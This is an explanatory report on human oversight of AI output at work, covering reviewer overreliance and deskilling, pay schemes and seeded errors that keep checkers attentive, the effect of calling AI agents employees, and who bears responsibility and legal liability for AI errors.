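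The group with the nearly perfect AI was told that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, yet people in the group followed only about 85% of them and were right about 85% of the time.

Results in medicine are similar. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials, by Goh and colleagues and by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved physicians' work but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues report that physicians were right in 70.8% of 736 decisions when they worked alone and in 82.6% after they saw the AI's answer. The AI itself was right in 644 of the 736, or 87.5%. Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, but with a wrong one in 67 of the 644 where it was right, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted every AI answer.

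But the 31 rescued answers show that the physicians knew things the AI had got wrong. Their overall accuracy suffered because they also overruled the AI, or failed to adopt its answer, when it was right. The recruiters could contribute less, since they knew little about each candidate and judged only mathematics. Collins's argument is strongest for narrow tasks like this, where the AI has all the relevant information and someone has measured its accuracy on similar cases. The argument also counts every error equally. If the errors that people correct are the expensive ones, a reviewer can lower the share of right answers and still save the organisation money.

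The comparison also needs a reliable answer key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a trial in which 51 participants judged 50 medical images before and after seeing an AI's output. According to the images' original labels, the AI led participants to correct 184 wrong decisions and change 59 right ones to wrong. Radiologists also set an independent standard, which gave a clear answer for 27 of the images. By that standard, participants corrected 61 decisions and made 40 wrong. The AI still helped, but by a much smaller margin. If a company scores its AI against old records that contain the same mistakes as the AI's training data, it will overrate the AI and underrate reviewers who rightly overrule it.

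### Losing the skill that reviewing needs

Reviewing may also make people worse at it over time. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, made the classic argument about people who supervised automated industrial processes. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to watch and to step in when something goes wrong. But operators keep up their skills and their sense of the current state of the process by doing routine work. The more the system does, the less prepared they are to step in. The problems left to them also tend to be the hardest, because the system has already dealt with the easy ones.

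Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge, and that they become more distant from the work they have to approve. Newcomers may never acquire these skills at all. Some users notice this loss of skill themselves. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their coding skills as rusty because AI now generated everything.

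*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* distinguishes overreliance from dependence, a lasting habit of letting the AI replace one's own judgement. Dependence can develop even if every answer is right, and it can lead to a loss of skill. Whether it does harm depends partly on the tool. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and the skills at risk, such as critical reasoning, are skills people need to judge the models' output.

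The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight such growths on the screen. It looked only at examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

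A fall of six percentage points within a few months is large, but the study was observational. It did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload, or in which patients were examined without AI, could explain some of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors worked without the AI and did not test whether they had become worse at noticing its mistakes.

The case that reviewers lose skill therefore depends on combining several findings. Skill clearly helps people catch errors, as the programmers and the mammogram readers showed, and the colonoscopy study suggests that skill can fade when an AI does part of the work. It would follow that reviewers get worse the longer they only review, but the evidence for this is indirect. In the programming experiment, people who often handed work to AI agents fixed about as many defects as people who seldom did. That comparison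 involved only 36 people, who differed in other ways, so it can't rule out a gradual decline.

Collins's objection makes this loss seem less serious on ordinary cases, because a company can do without a skill if the AI is better at it. But the company still needs that skill for the cases the AI gets wrong. The supervisor at the invoice desk recognises a bad currency conversion because she spent years correcting them. Her successor may only ever have approved the AI's entries, most of which were right.

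## What it costs to keep people checking a reliable AI

A reviewer with the right skills still has to decide whether to use them on each entry. Checking takes effort, and if an AI is nearly always right, the reviewer will nearly always find nothing wrong. As the AI's errors become rarer, she gains less by looking for them, so her employer has to pay her more to keep looking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school who have studied this problem, call it the human-AI contracting paradox.

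According to Knowledge at Wharton, firms may then give up careful human review even where it would give the best results. They may delay adopting a better AI, use it without proper review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people attentive. A weaker AI was also the better choice in Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, but that model assumed a fixed value to the recruiter of making a right decision. Bastani and Cachon ask what it would cost the employer to raise that value.

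### Paying for correct results

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to a wide range of payment schemes. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see, and catches an error with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it:

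accuracy = 1 − p × (1 − q(e))

If the AI's error rate p is 0.5%, the final work is 99.5% accurate when a reviewer catches no errors and 100% accurate when a reviewer catches them all. An employer who pays reviewers for accuracy is therefore rewarding a difference of half a percentage point.

In the simplest version, e is itself the detection rate and effort costs e²/2. Suppose we measure this in dollars, so that a check thorough enough to catch every error costs the supervisor $0.50 worth of effort, and one that catches half of them costs $0.125. The company pays her R for each correct entry. Her average gain per entry is

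R × (1 − p + p × e) − e²/2

A little more effort raises her pay at the rate R × p and her effort cost at the rate e, so she stops where e = R × p. To keep her catching half of the errors, the company has to pay the following:

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct entry | Her average pay per entry | What she would earn by approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 | $24.75 | $24.50 |
| 0.5% | $100 | $99.75 | $99.50 |
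| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

Checking always adds $0.25 to her pay. The rest rewards her for the AI's accuracy, and it grows as the AI improves.

Yin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct outputs, and the reviewer cares only about average pay, the employer must pay at least C/p per item, where C depends on the effort required. Spot checks don't lower this minimum, because a company that verifies one entry in ten has to make the reward for a verified entry ten times as high.

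A second theorem covers more complicated rules, such as bonuses for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers. If pay depends only on accuracy, pay must still grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the minimum pay is C × log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, 1/p quadruples, but log(1/p) grows by only about 35%.

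The proof of the second theorem requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A company that knows its AI's current error rate can pay much less for the same effort. In the example with 0.5% errors, it could pay about $0.50 an entry by offering a bonus of about $165 for each batch of 200 entries without a mistake. However, the company would have to verify all 200 entries to know whether to pay the bonus, and change the scheme whenever the AI improved.

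The theorems also assume that pay is never negative, which rules out fines. A fine of $100 for each missed error would give the supervisor the same incentive and cost her only $0.25 per entry on average. But a single fine would be 800 times the value of her effort in checking that entry, and few employees would accept such terms. A bounty of $100 for each real error she finds would also average $0.25 per entry. The theorems don't cover this bounty because it depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as whether the final entry is right. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the bounty would have to rise to $500, and the company would not learn how many errors she had missed.

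Employers can also reduce the effort of checking. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes inspection faster or easier. In the model, halving the effort halves the reward needed. The reward can also be smaller if the supervisor knows where to look for errors. If all 50 of a month's errors were among 500 entries that the supervisor could identify, the error rate in that group would be 10%, and a reward of $5 per correct entry would be enough. Knowledge at Wharton therefore advises firms to prefer an AI that is predictably weak at some tasks to one that is equally reliable at all of them.

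### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose to separate the reward for checking from the AI's own error rate. The employer plants seeded errors, known mistakes that the researchers call sentinel tasks, in a random share ρ of the items. The reviewer gets a bonus b for each one she corrects. She can't tell which items are seeded, so she has to choose the same effort for all of them. Her average gain is

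ρ × b × e − e²/2

and she stops where e = ρ × b. With 5% of entries seeded and a bonus of $10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she again catches half of the errors. The average bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = $0.25 per entry. The AI's error rate appears nowhere in this calculation, so the bonus stays the same however good the AI becomes.

Ordinary test questions with known answers would not have this effect. If the AI usually gets them right, a reviewer who approves everything will usually pass.

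Seeding keeps the cost per entry constant, but the cost per real error found rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Of 10,000 entries the supervisor reviews, 500 are seeded and 9,500 are real. She earns $2,500 in bonuses. If the AI errs on 2% of the real entries, she finds 95 real errors, at about $26 each. At 0.5% she finds about 24, at $105 each, and at 0.1% about 5, at more than $500 each. Preparing the seeds costs extra. If the AI is accurate enough, it can be cheaper to let the remaining errors through, depending on how much damage they do.

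The researchers tested their scheme in simulations of data labelling, combined with a method for choosing which items to send to people. Compared with methods that ignored incentives, it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. No people took part, and the simulated labellers followed the effort formula. The scheme still performed better when they responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the employer expected.

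### False images in airport screening

Airports have long done something similar with screeners, the security staff who search X-ray images of baggage. Threat image projection occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. The added images make threats appear more often, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets, and they give screeners feedback that real work seldom provides.

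Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million false images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system added a false image to 2.9% of bags. When screeners pressed a button to report a threat, they learned at once whether the image was false. If it was, they had to examine the bag again without the image. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

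Screeners' scores on false images are some guide to how well they find real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on false images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found a larger share of the false images than of the real items, so someone who catches 90% of a company's seeded errors may catch less than 90% of the real ones.

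Fair comparisons between people need many seeds. When scores have consequences for staff, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching 0.8 took 214 false images per screener on average, and reaching 0.9 took 481. If similar numbers applied in an office, the invoice supervisor would see enough seeds in a month, but someone who reviews 200 contracts a month, 5% of them seeded, would need almost two years to reach 0.8.

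Average scores at the airport also rose over the four years, to above 90%. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the images that almost everyone finds.

A company may need to worry more about seeds that are too easy to find than about seeds that look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners saw flaws in 24% of a representative sample of false images. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 screeners search for the false items. Screeners found items that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag about 6.5 percentage points more often. Only one image in six had this flaw, so it raised the overall detection rate by about one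 point. Simple bags distorted the results more, as the detection rate fell by about ten points when the researchers left them out.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only see threats as false images may assume a bag is safe when the system reports no false image. An invoice supervisor could make the same mistake if she queried an entry, learned it wasn't a test and assumed it was correct. Neither team compared screening with and without false images, so it is unclear how much the images increase attention.

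### Planting errors in office work

A company can make seeds by altering the AI's output or by reusing real AI errors that someone has already corrected. It can make as many altered outputs as it wants, but they have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes. If every seed is a pair of swapped digits, the supervisor will learn to look for swapped digits. Reused errors are realistic, but a company with an accurate AI has few of them, and old errors may go out of date when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the AI makes. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two.

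Seeds can still motivate checking when reviewers have some idea of what they look like. If the supervisor thinks an ordinary entry has a 4% chance of being a seed, instead of 5%, her effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Her incentive to examine the other entries disappears only if she can recognise every seed before checking. The seeds can also be somewhat easier to correct than real errors if finding them takes the same work, as in proofreading, where most of the effort goes into careful reading.

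A seeded invoice could lead to a real payment, unlike a false bomb, which exists only on a screen. The company therefore has to replace each seed with the correct entry before the invoice leaves review, even if the supervisor missed the seed. It can do this because it already knows the correct entry. This is much harder with an AI agent whose actions take effect at once, because there is no review stage in which to remove the seed.

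### A test of bonuses for independent work

Employers could instead pay people to rely less on the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a calculation. Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%. A right answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $1, and working out the answer takes effort worth $0.20. On average, the person's own answer is worth 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.20 = $0.40 and the AI's is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50, so following the AI pays better even though the person would be right more often.

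The researchers gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or choose one themselves. A third of the participants earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another third earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for any correct answer they chose themselves. The rest earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus available only where the AI's confidence was low.

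| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose an answer themselves, but the same one as the AI | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance of the AI's answers. But some participants entered the AI's answer themselves to collect the bonus, and several admitted it. The table overstates how common this was, because people who work independently often reach the same answer as the AI. Seeded errors close this loophole, because a reviewer who copies the AI's answer on a seeded item earns nothing.

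The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Accuracy was one percentage point higher with the targeted bonus, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant in Holstein and colleagues' weighted test, but it would be too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60. The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images where people tend to outperform the AI, with 57% correct compared with 50% without a bonus. But it increased mental effort and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16 without one.

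### When employers stop paying for care

If careful work becomes too expensive to motivate, an employer may redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model this choice. A worker can work carefully, which always produces a good result, or do the minimum, which produces one with probability q. The employer sees the result but not the effort, and cannot pay a negative wage. To make careful work worthwhile, the wage for a good result must be at least

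(cost of careful work − cost of minimal work) / (1 − q)

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier, but minimal work more so. They cite research in which AI mostly sped up the early stages of a task and helped weaker workers most.

Suppose a good result is worth 60 to the firm, minimal work succeeds 80% of the time, and the worker could get 7 elsewhere. Before AI, careful work costs the worker 10 and minimal work costs 6, so the wage must be at least 4/0.2 = 20 to make careful work worthwhile for the worker. With AI, the costs fall to 9 and 2, and the required wage rises to 7/0.2 = 35. The firm can instead accept minimal work and pay 9, just enough to keep the worker.

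| | Careful job before AI | Careful job with AI | Minimal job with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 20 | 35 | 9 |
| Firm's average profit | 40 | 25 | 39 |
| Worker's wage minus effort cost | 10 | 26 | 7 |

The firm switches to the minimal job, although careful work would create more value in total. The firm and its workers both end up worse off than before AI was available. The firm might prefer to do without AI, but workers can often use a chatbot without telling anyone, and it makes their work easier at any given wage. In the model, firms are most likely to switch when workers have poor job alternatives.

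The theory's main assumption may not hold for every reviewing job. An AI can make careless review easier by drafting a plausible approval note, but it can also make careful review easier by showing the relevant line of the invoice beside each entry. If it reduced the effort of careful review by more than the effort of minimal review, the wage required for careful review would fall and the careful job would be easier to keep.

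### Professional norms and monitoring

These models assume that reviewers check only for money, or do no more than a fixed minimum of checking without it. Many auditors, nurses and editors would object that they check because it is their job. Knowledge at Wharton states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. Whether that is true depends on what the reviewer cares about.

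Suppose the supervisor gets no bonus but values every error she catches as if it earned her $20. Her effort is then 20 × p, which is 40% when the AI errs on 2% of entries and 10% when it errs on 0.5%. This motive weakens as errors become rarer, as a reward for accuracy does. If she instead takes pride in checking properly, whether or not she finds errors, her effort does not depend on the error rate. Norms of this second kind, such as a surgical team's habit of counting every sponge, could persist even when the AI is very reliable.

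Giving people authority over decisions may also help keep them checking. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes research by Athey and co-authors, who argue that people try harder when the decision is theirs. An employer may therefore benefit from leaving a decision with a person even if the AI would decide better. By the same reasoning, a supervisor whose approval is a formality has less reason to read the invoice.

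Experiments give the norms objection some support. The recruiters Dell'Acqua studied spent about as long on each application with the better AI as without any AI, so their effort did not fall sharply. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' experiment solved about half of the images themselves without a bonus for doing so, although they earned money for correct answers. The programmers who reviewed an AI agent's code nearly always went beyond the compulsory tests, though they often checked the wrong things.

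More pay would not necessarily have helped those programmers. Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer who makes a full effort catches every error. A more realistic formula appears in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026):

chance of catching an error = 1 − exp(−α × s)

where s is effort, from 0 to 1, and α is the reviewer's ability to verify the work. At full effort, a reviewer with an α of 1 catches 63% of errors, and one with an α of 0.3 catches 26%. A bonus can raise s, but α depends on skill and on the tools available.

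Employers can also monitor effort directly. Yin and colleagues' theorems apply only when pay depends solely on accuracy, and Fahn and colleagues find that AI always raises profits if the employer can specify careful work in the contract and verify it. Software can record whether the supervisor opened an invoice and how long she kept it open. But she can open an invoice without reading it, and she has more reason to do so once her pay depends on the record.

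Seeded errors measure whether a reviewer finds mistakes and are useful even without a bonus. European Union rules, for example, require extra training for screeners whose scores on false images fall below a threshold. That approach may suit salaried staff, because Holstein and colleagues expect bonuses to be harder to introduce for them. The company should also count the correct entries the reviewer queries, because otherwise she can improve her score by querying almost everything.

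## Who is held responsible for an AI's error

Whom staff blame for an AI's error, whom the organisation holds to account and who is liable in law are separate questions that can have different answers. Suppose the AI at the invoice desk enters an old bank account for a supplier, the supervisor approves the entry, and $40,000 goes to the wrong company. Her colleagues may blame the AI, while her manager may still hold her responsible because she approved the payment. The supplier will probably demand its money from the organisation regardless of whom they blame.

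Who staff believe is responsible for an AI's errors can affect how carefully they check its output. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that automation bias fell when researchers made people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Greater proficiency with AI did not reliably reduce this bias.

### AI employees on the organisational chart

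Some companies now present AI agents as staff. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The researchers illustrate the practice with an imaginary accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and prepares them for a human manager, who must approve each payment.

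About a week later, the researchers invited the same managers to an experiment to test whether such a label changes how people review work. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Managers in human resources received job descriptions, and those in finance received budgets. Everyone in a field received the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the stated author. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Others read that the author was an employee they supervised, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

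The analysis covers 813 managers, 713 of whom submitted reviewed documents. Whether the drafts were attributed to an AI tool or an AI employee made no statistically significant difference to the main results across the whole sample.

The results were different among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on a chart. Wiles and colleagues scored each review with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

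where P is the share of flagged passages that really were errors and R is the detection rate. For example, a manager who flags ten passages, seven of them real errors, in documents with 20 errors has a P of 0.7, an R of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.47. In this subgroup, the average F1 was 0.44 with the AI-tool label and about 7 points lower with the AI-employee label, a fall of 16%. The detection rate alone fell from 37% to about 30%.

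HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives the same 16% fall in errors found for the version of the paper published in July 2026. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the same team, puts the fall at 18%.

Managers in the subgroup were also more likely to ask for another reviewer when an unnecessary request would cost them part of their reward. Half of them did so with the AI-tool label and about 72% with the AI-employee label, an increase of 22 points, or 44%. They also divided responsibility for the documents differently:

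| Share of responsibility assigned to | AI-tool label | AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | 51% | 42% |
| The manager's team | 21% | 24% |
| The AI system | 19% | 27% |
| The organisation's leaders | 8% | 5% |

Even when the AI was labelled an employee, managers assigned the largest share of responsibility to themselves. But Wiles and colleagues argue that any share assigned to the AI creates an "accountability wedge", because an AI can't lose its job, forgo a bonus or pay damages. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that another manager described how people at a company with an agent called Kevin ask why Kevin made a mistake.

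Wiles explained the effect to HCAMag using a spreadsheet as an example. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet usually blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made the mistake.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

News reports have sometimes presented the result as if it applied to managers in general. For example, *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) reports the 18% fall without mentioning the subgroup. For most managers in the experiment, the label made no clear difference.

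The subgroup was also small. If 23% of the managers who submitted documents came from companies with AI agents on a chart, there were about 55 such managers for each label. The label's effect on F1 differed by 8.4 points between managers with and without such agents, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 16 points. The evidence for a difference in requests for review is much stronger (p ≈ 0.004). The differences in how managers divided responsibility are significant only at the 10% level.

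Researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, so it matters whether they chose this comparison in advance. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the labels and outcomes but does not mention organisational charts. The full analysis plan is not public. The researchers did ask about charts before the experiment, so the labels can't have influenced the answers. They also had a theoretical reason to expect the difference, since "AI employee" may seem like empty talk to someone whose company has none.

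Companies that list AI agents on organisation charts tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, industry or daily AI use could explain the result. Grouping managers by any of these factors did not produce a similar difference in detection or requests for review. However, managers at companies with up to 1,000 employees assigned 5.5 points more responsibility to the AI when it was labelled an employee, while their detection of errors did not clearly change. People can therefore hold an AI more responsible without becoming worse at checking its work.

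The descriptions of the author differed in more than the label. Managers in the AI-tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had drafted the documents for them. A manager might reasonably check a draft less closely if it comes from an assistant that has been on the team for six months, whatever its job title. Some managers also missed or forgot the description. When asked later who had written the drafts, about 24% of the AI-tool group and 11% of the AI-employee group answered wrongly.

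The increase in requests for review is hard to judge. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, who calls it "passing the buck" and points out that it makes work for somebody else. But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them if they had found more. The average manager in the subgroup found well under half, so a request was often the right choice. By this standard, the AI-employee label made managers in the subgroup about 17 points more likely to choose correctly, although it also made them worse at finding errors. Whether a company gains overall depends on how much the second reviewer costs and how many errors that reviewer finds.

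The experiment is good evidence that a label can matter in companies that take the label seriously, but weak evidence about the size of the effect. A company still loses little by acting on it. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who answers for each agent's work, setting minimum standards for review, and ensuring that a request for a second review does not replace the first reviewer's own checking. A company can take these steps whether or not its AI has a name.

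### When people put more responsibility on the human

Working with an AI can also increase the share of responsibility that people assign to the human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people across four experiments read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team was either a person and an AI or two people. In the scenario, an investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant an equal split.

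| Mistake | Whose responsibility | Paired with an AI | Paired with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first study) | Participant's own | 48 | 41 |
| Loans too large to repay | Participant's own | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Participant's own | 56 | 45 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth study) | Another person's | 64 | 55 |
| Falsified financial information | Another person's | 65 | 51 |
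| Wrong file numbers | Another person's | 65 | 54 |

Participants gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility when they imagined working with another person, and between 48 and 59 out of 100 when they imagined working with an AI. This difference was about as large for a filing error that made another team work overtime as for falsified financial information.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. Participants rated the human's autonomy much higher relative to an AI teammate than relative to another person, and this difference statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy and did not vary it, so they can't show that it caused the effect. They also tested two other explanations, but participants did not feel that their self-worth was under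 more threat with an AI partner, and their views of the AI's mental abilities did not account for the effect.

The researchers did not preregister any of the four studies, all of which used imagined mistakes at a bank. Participants faced no consequences for accepting blame, whereas an employee might risk losing a bonus or a job. The scale also required participants to divide responsibility between the two team members, so they couldn't blame the bank for putting the team together or the supplier that built the AI.

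Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while the main result from Wiles and colleagues, which seems to contradict theirs, compares two descriptions of an AI. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues also allows a comparison between the AI employee and the human employee. Managers without AI agents on their company's chart took about 4 points more responsibility for the AI employee's drafts than for the human's, the same direction that Nyilasy and colleagues found. Managers with such agents took about 6 points less, but both estimates are imprecise.

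Perceived autonomy could explain why the two groups of managers differed. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect they found might reverse if an organisation gave an AI broad authority of its own. Managers may infer such authority from an AI's job title and place on the organisation chart, particularly if they are used to seeing AI agents there.

Timing may also affect whom people hold responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues asked about responsibility after an investigation had found serious fault with the team, but Wiles and colleagues asked after a routine review, when nobody had reported any harm. A supervisor might therefore regard an AI's entries as the AI's work while approving them, but blame herself once a payment goes missing. That would be bad for both her and the company, because she would feel responsible only when it was too late to check the entries. Nobody has yet followed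 the same people through both stages.

### Responsibility without control

Whether it is fair to blame the supervisor depends on how much control they had. In the 1980s, the psychologist David Woods described a "responsibility-authority double bind" in systems where a computer proposes a solution and a person remains responsible for the outcome. The computer controls most of the exchange, and the person has to filter out its bad solutions, often with little help. They are responsible for the mistake if they accept a bad solution, but if they reject a good one, they have to answer for the delay and for overruling a system that is usually right.

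The supervisor at the invoice desk can refuse any entry, but she has 10,000 to approve in a month of about 160 working hours, or less than a minute for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she would need about 333 hours. Wiles and colleagues cite a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control and comes from information and initiative. The supervisor has formal authority over every payment but real authority over only those she has time to understand.

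In some of the workplaces that Lee and colleagues studied, managers had to justify departing from an AI's recommendation. Such a rule makes it safer for managers to agree with the AI even when they have doubts, although they remain responsible for the result.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can be blamed when it fails. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

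One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings available to the operators suggested there was too much water. The operators shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described wider problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

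Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that blaming them alone left out the people who designed the control room, told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish makes a similar argument about the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in an aircraft whose pilots operated the flight controls through computers.

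These are case studies of famous accidents, so they can't show how often such blame occurs in offices. But in experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants also put more responsibility on the human, even when they had no information about who was at fault. An operator who is at fault can still get more than a fair share of the blame. Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that the driver was looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about inattention.

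An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea to days when nothing goes wrong. Staff who quietly correct an AI's output prevent many failures, but the AI gets the credit for being reliable. At the invoice desk, a manager who sees few wrong payments may conclude that the AI needs less supervision, even though the number is low because the supervisor corrects its errors.

Responsibility can also fall on staff because nobody has decided where it belongs. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) studied an AI system that answered employees' questions about human resources. Employees may rely on such answers in decisions about pay or leave, and they may trust an answer because their employer has approved the system. The study argues that without clear information about sources, a procedure for raising doubts and rules about who is accountable, responsibility for accuracy falls on the employee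 and not on the organisation that introduced the system. It therefore treats links to the original documents as part of the organisation's accountability arrangements. BSI, the British standards body, finds limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for their AI.

### Who answers to courts and customers

Courts hold lawyers responsible for invented citations in the documents they file. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had done the research, and another had signed the brief without checking it. In June 2023, the judge ordered both lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented cases after the other side and the court questioned them. The judge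 wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

Under the federal rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. The double bind is weaker here than at the invoice desk, because a lawyer can look up a handful of cases in a few minutes and has the authority to delete any that don't exist.

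In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings. It also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures against the problem, because guidance alone had not been enough. The individual lawyer is still responsible for the document, but the court also expects the people in charge to make such errors less likely.

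Companies have had little success in holding a chatbot responsible for what it says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a customer had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the British Columbia tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why the customer should have known that one page of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

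Moffatt was a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning does not depend on anything new about AI, because a business is generally responsible for what it tells its customers. The case also shows that whom staff blame for an error matters little to an outsider, since the customer would have had a claim against Air Canada even if its staff had blamed the chatbot. The airline might in turn have had a claim against the chatbot's supplier, depending on their contract.

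### What insurers exclude

Some insurers have begun to exclude claims over AI errors, so a company that is liable for one may not be covered. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI.

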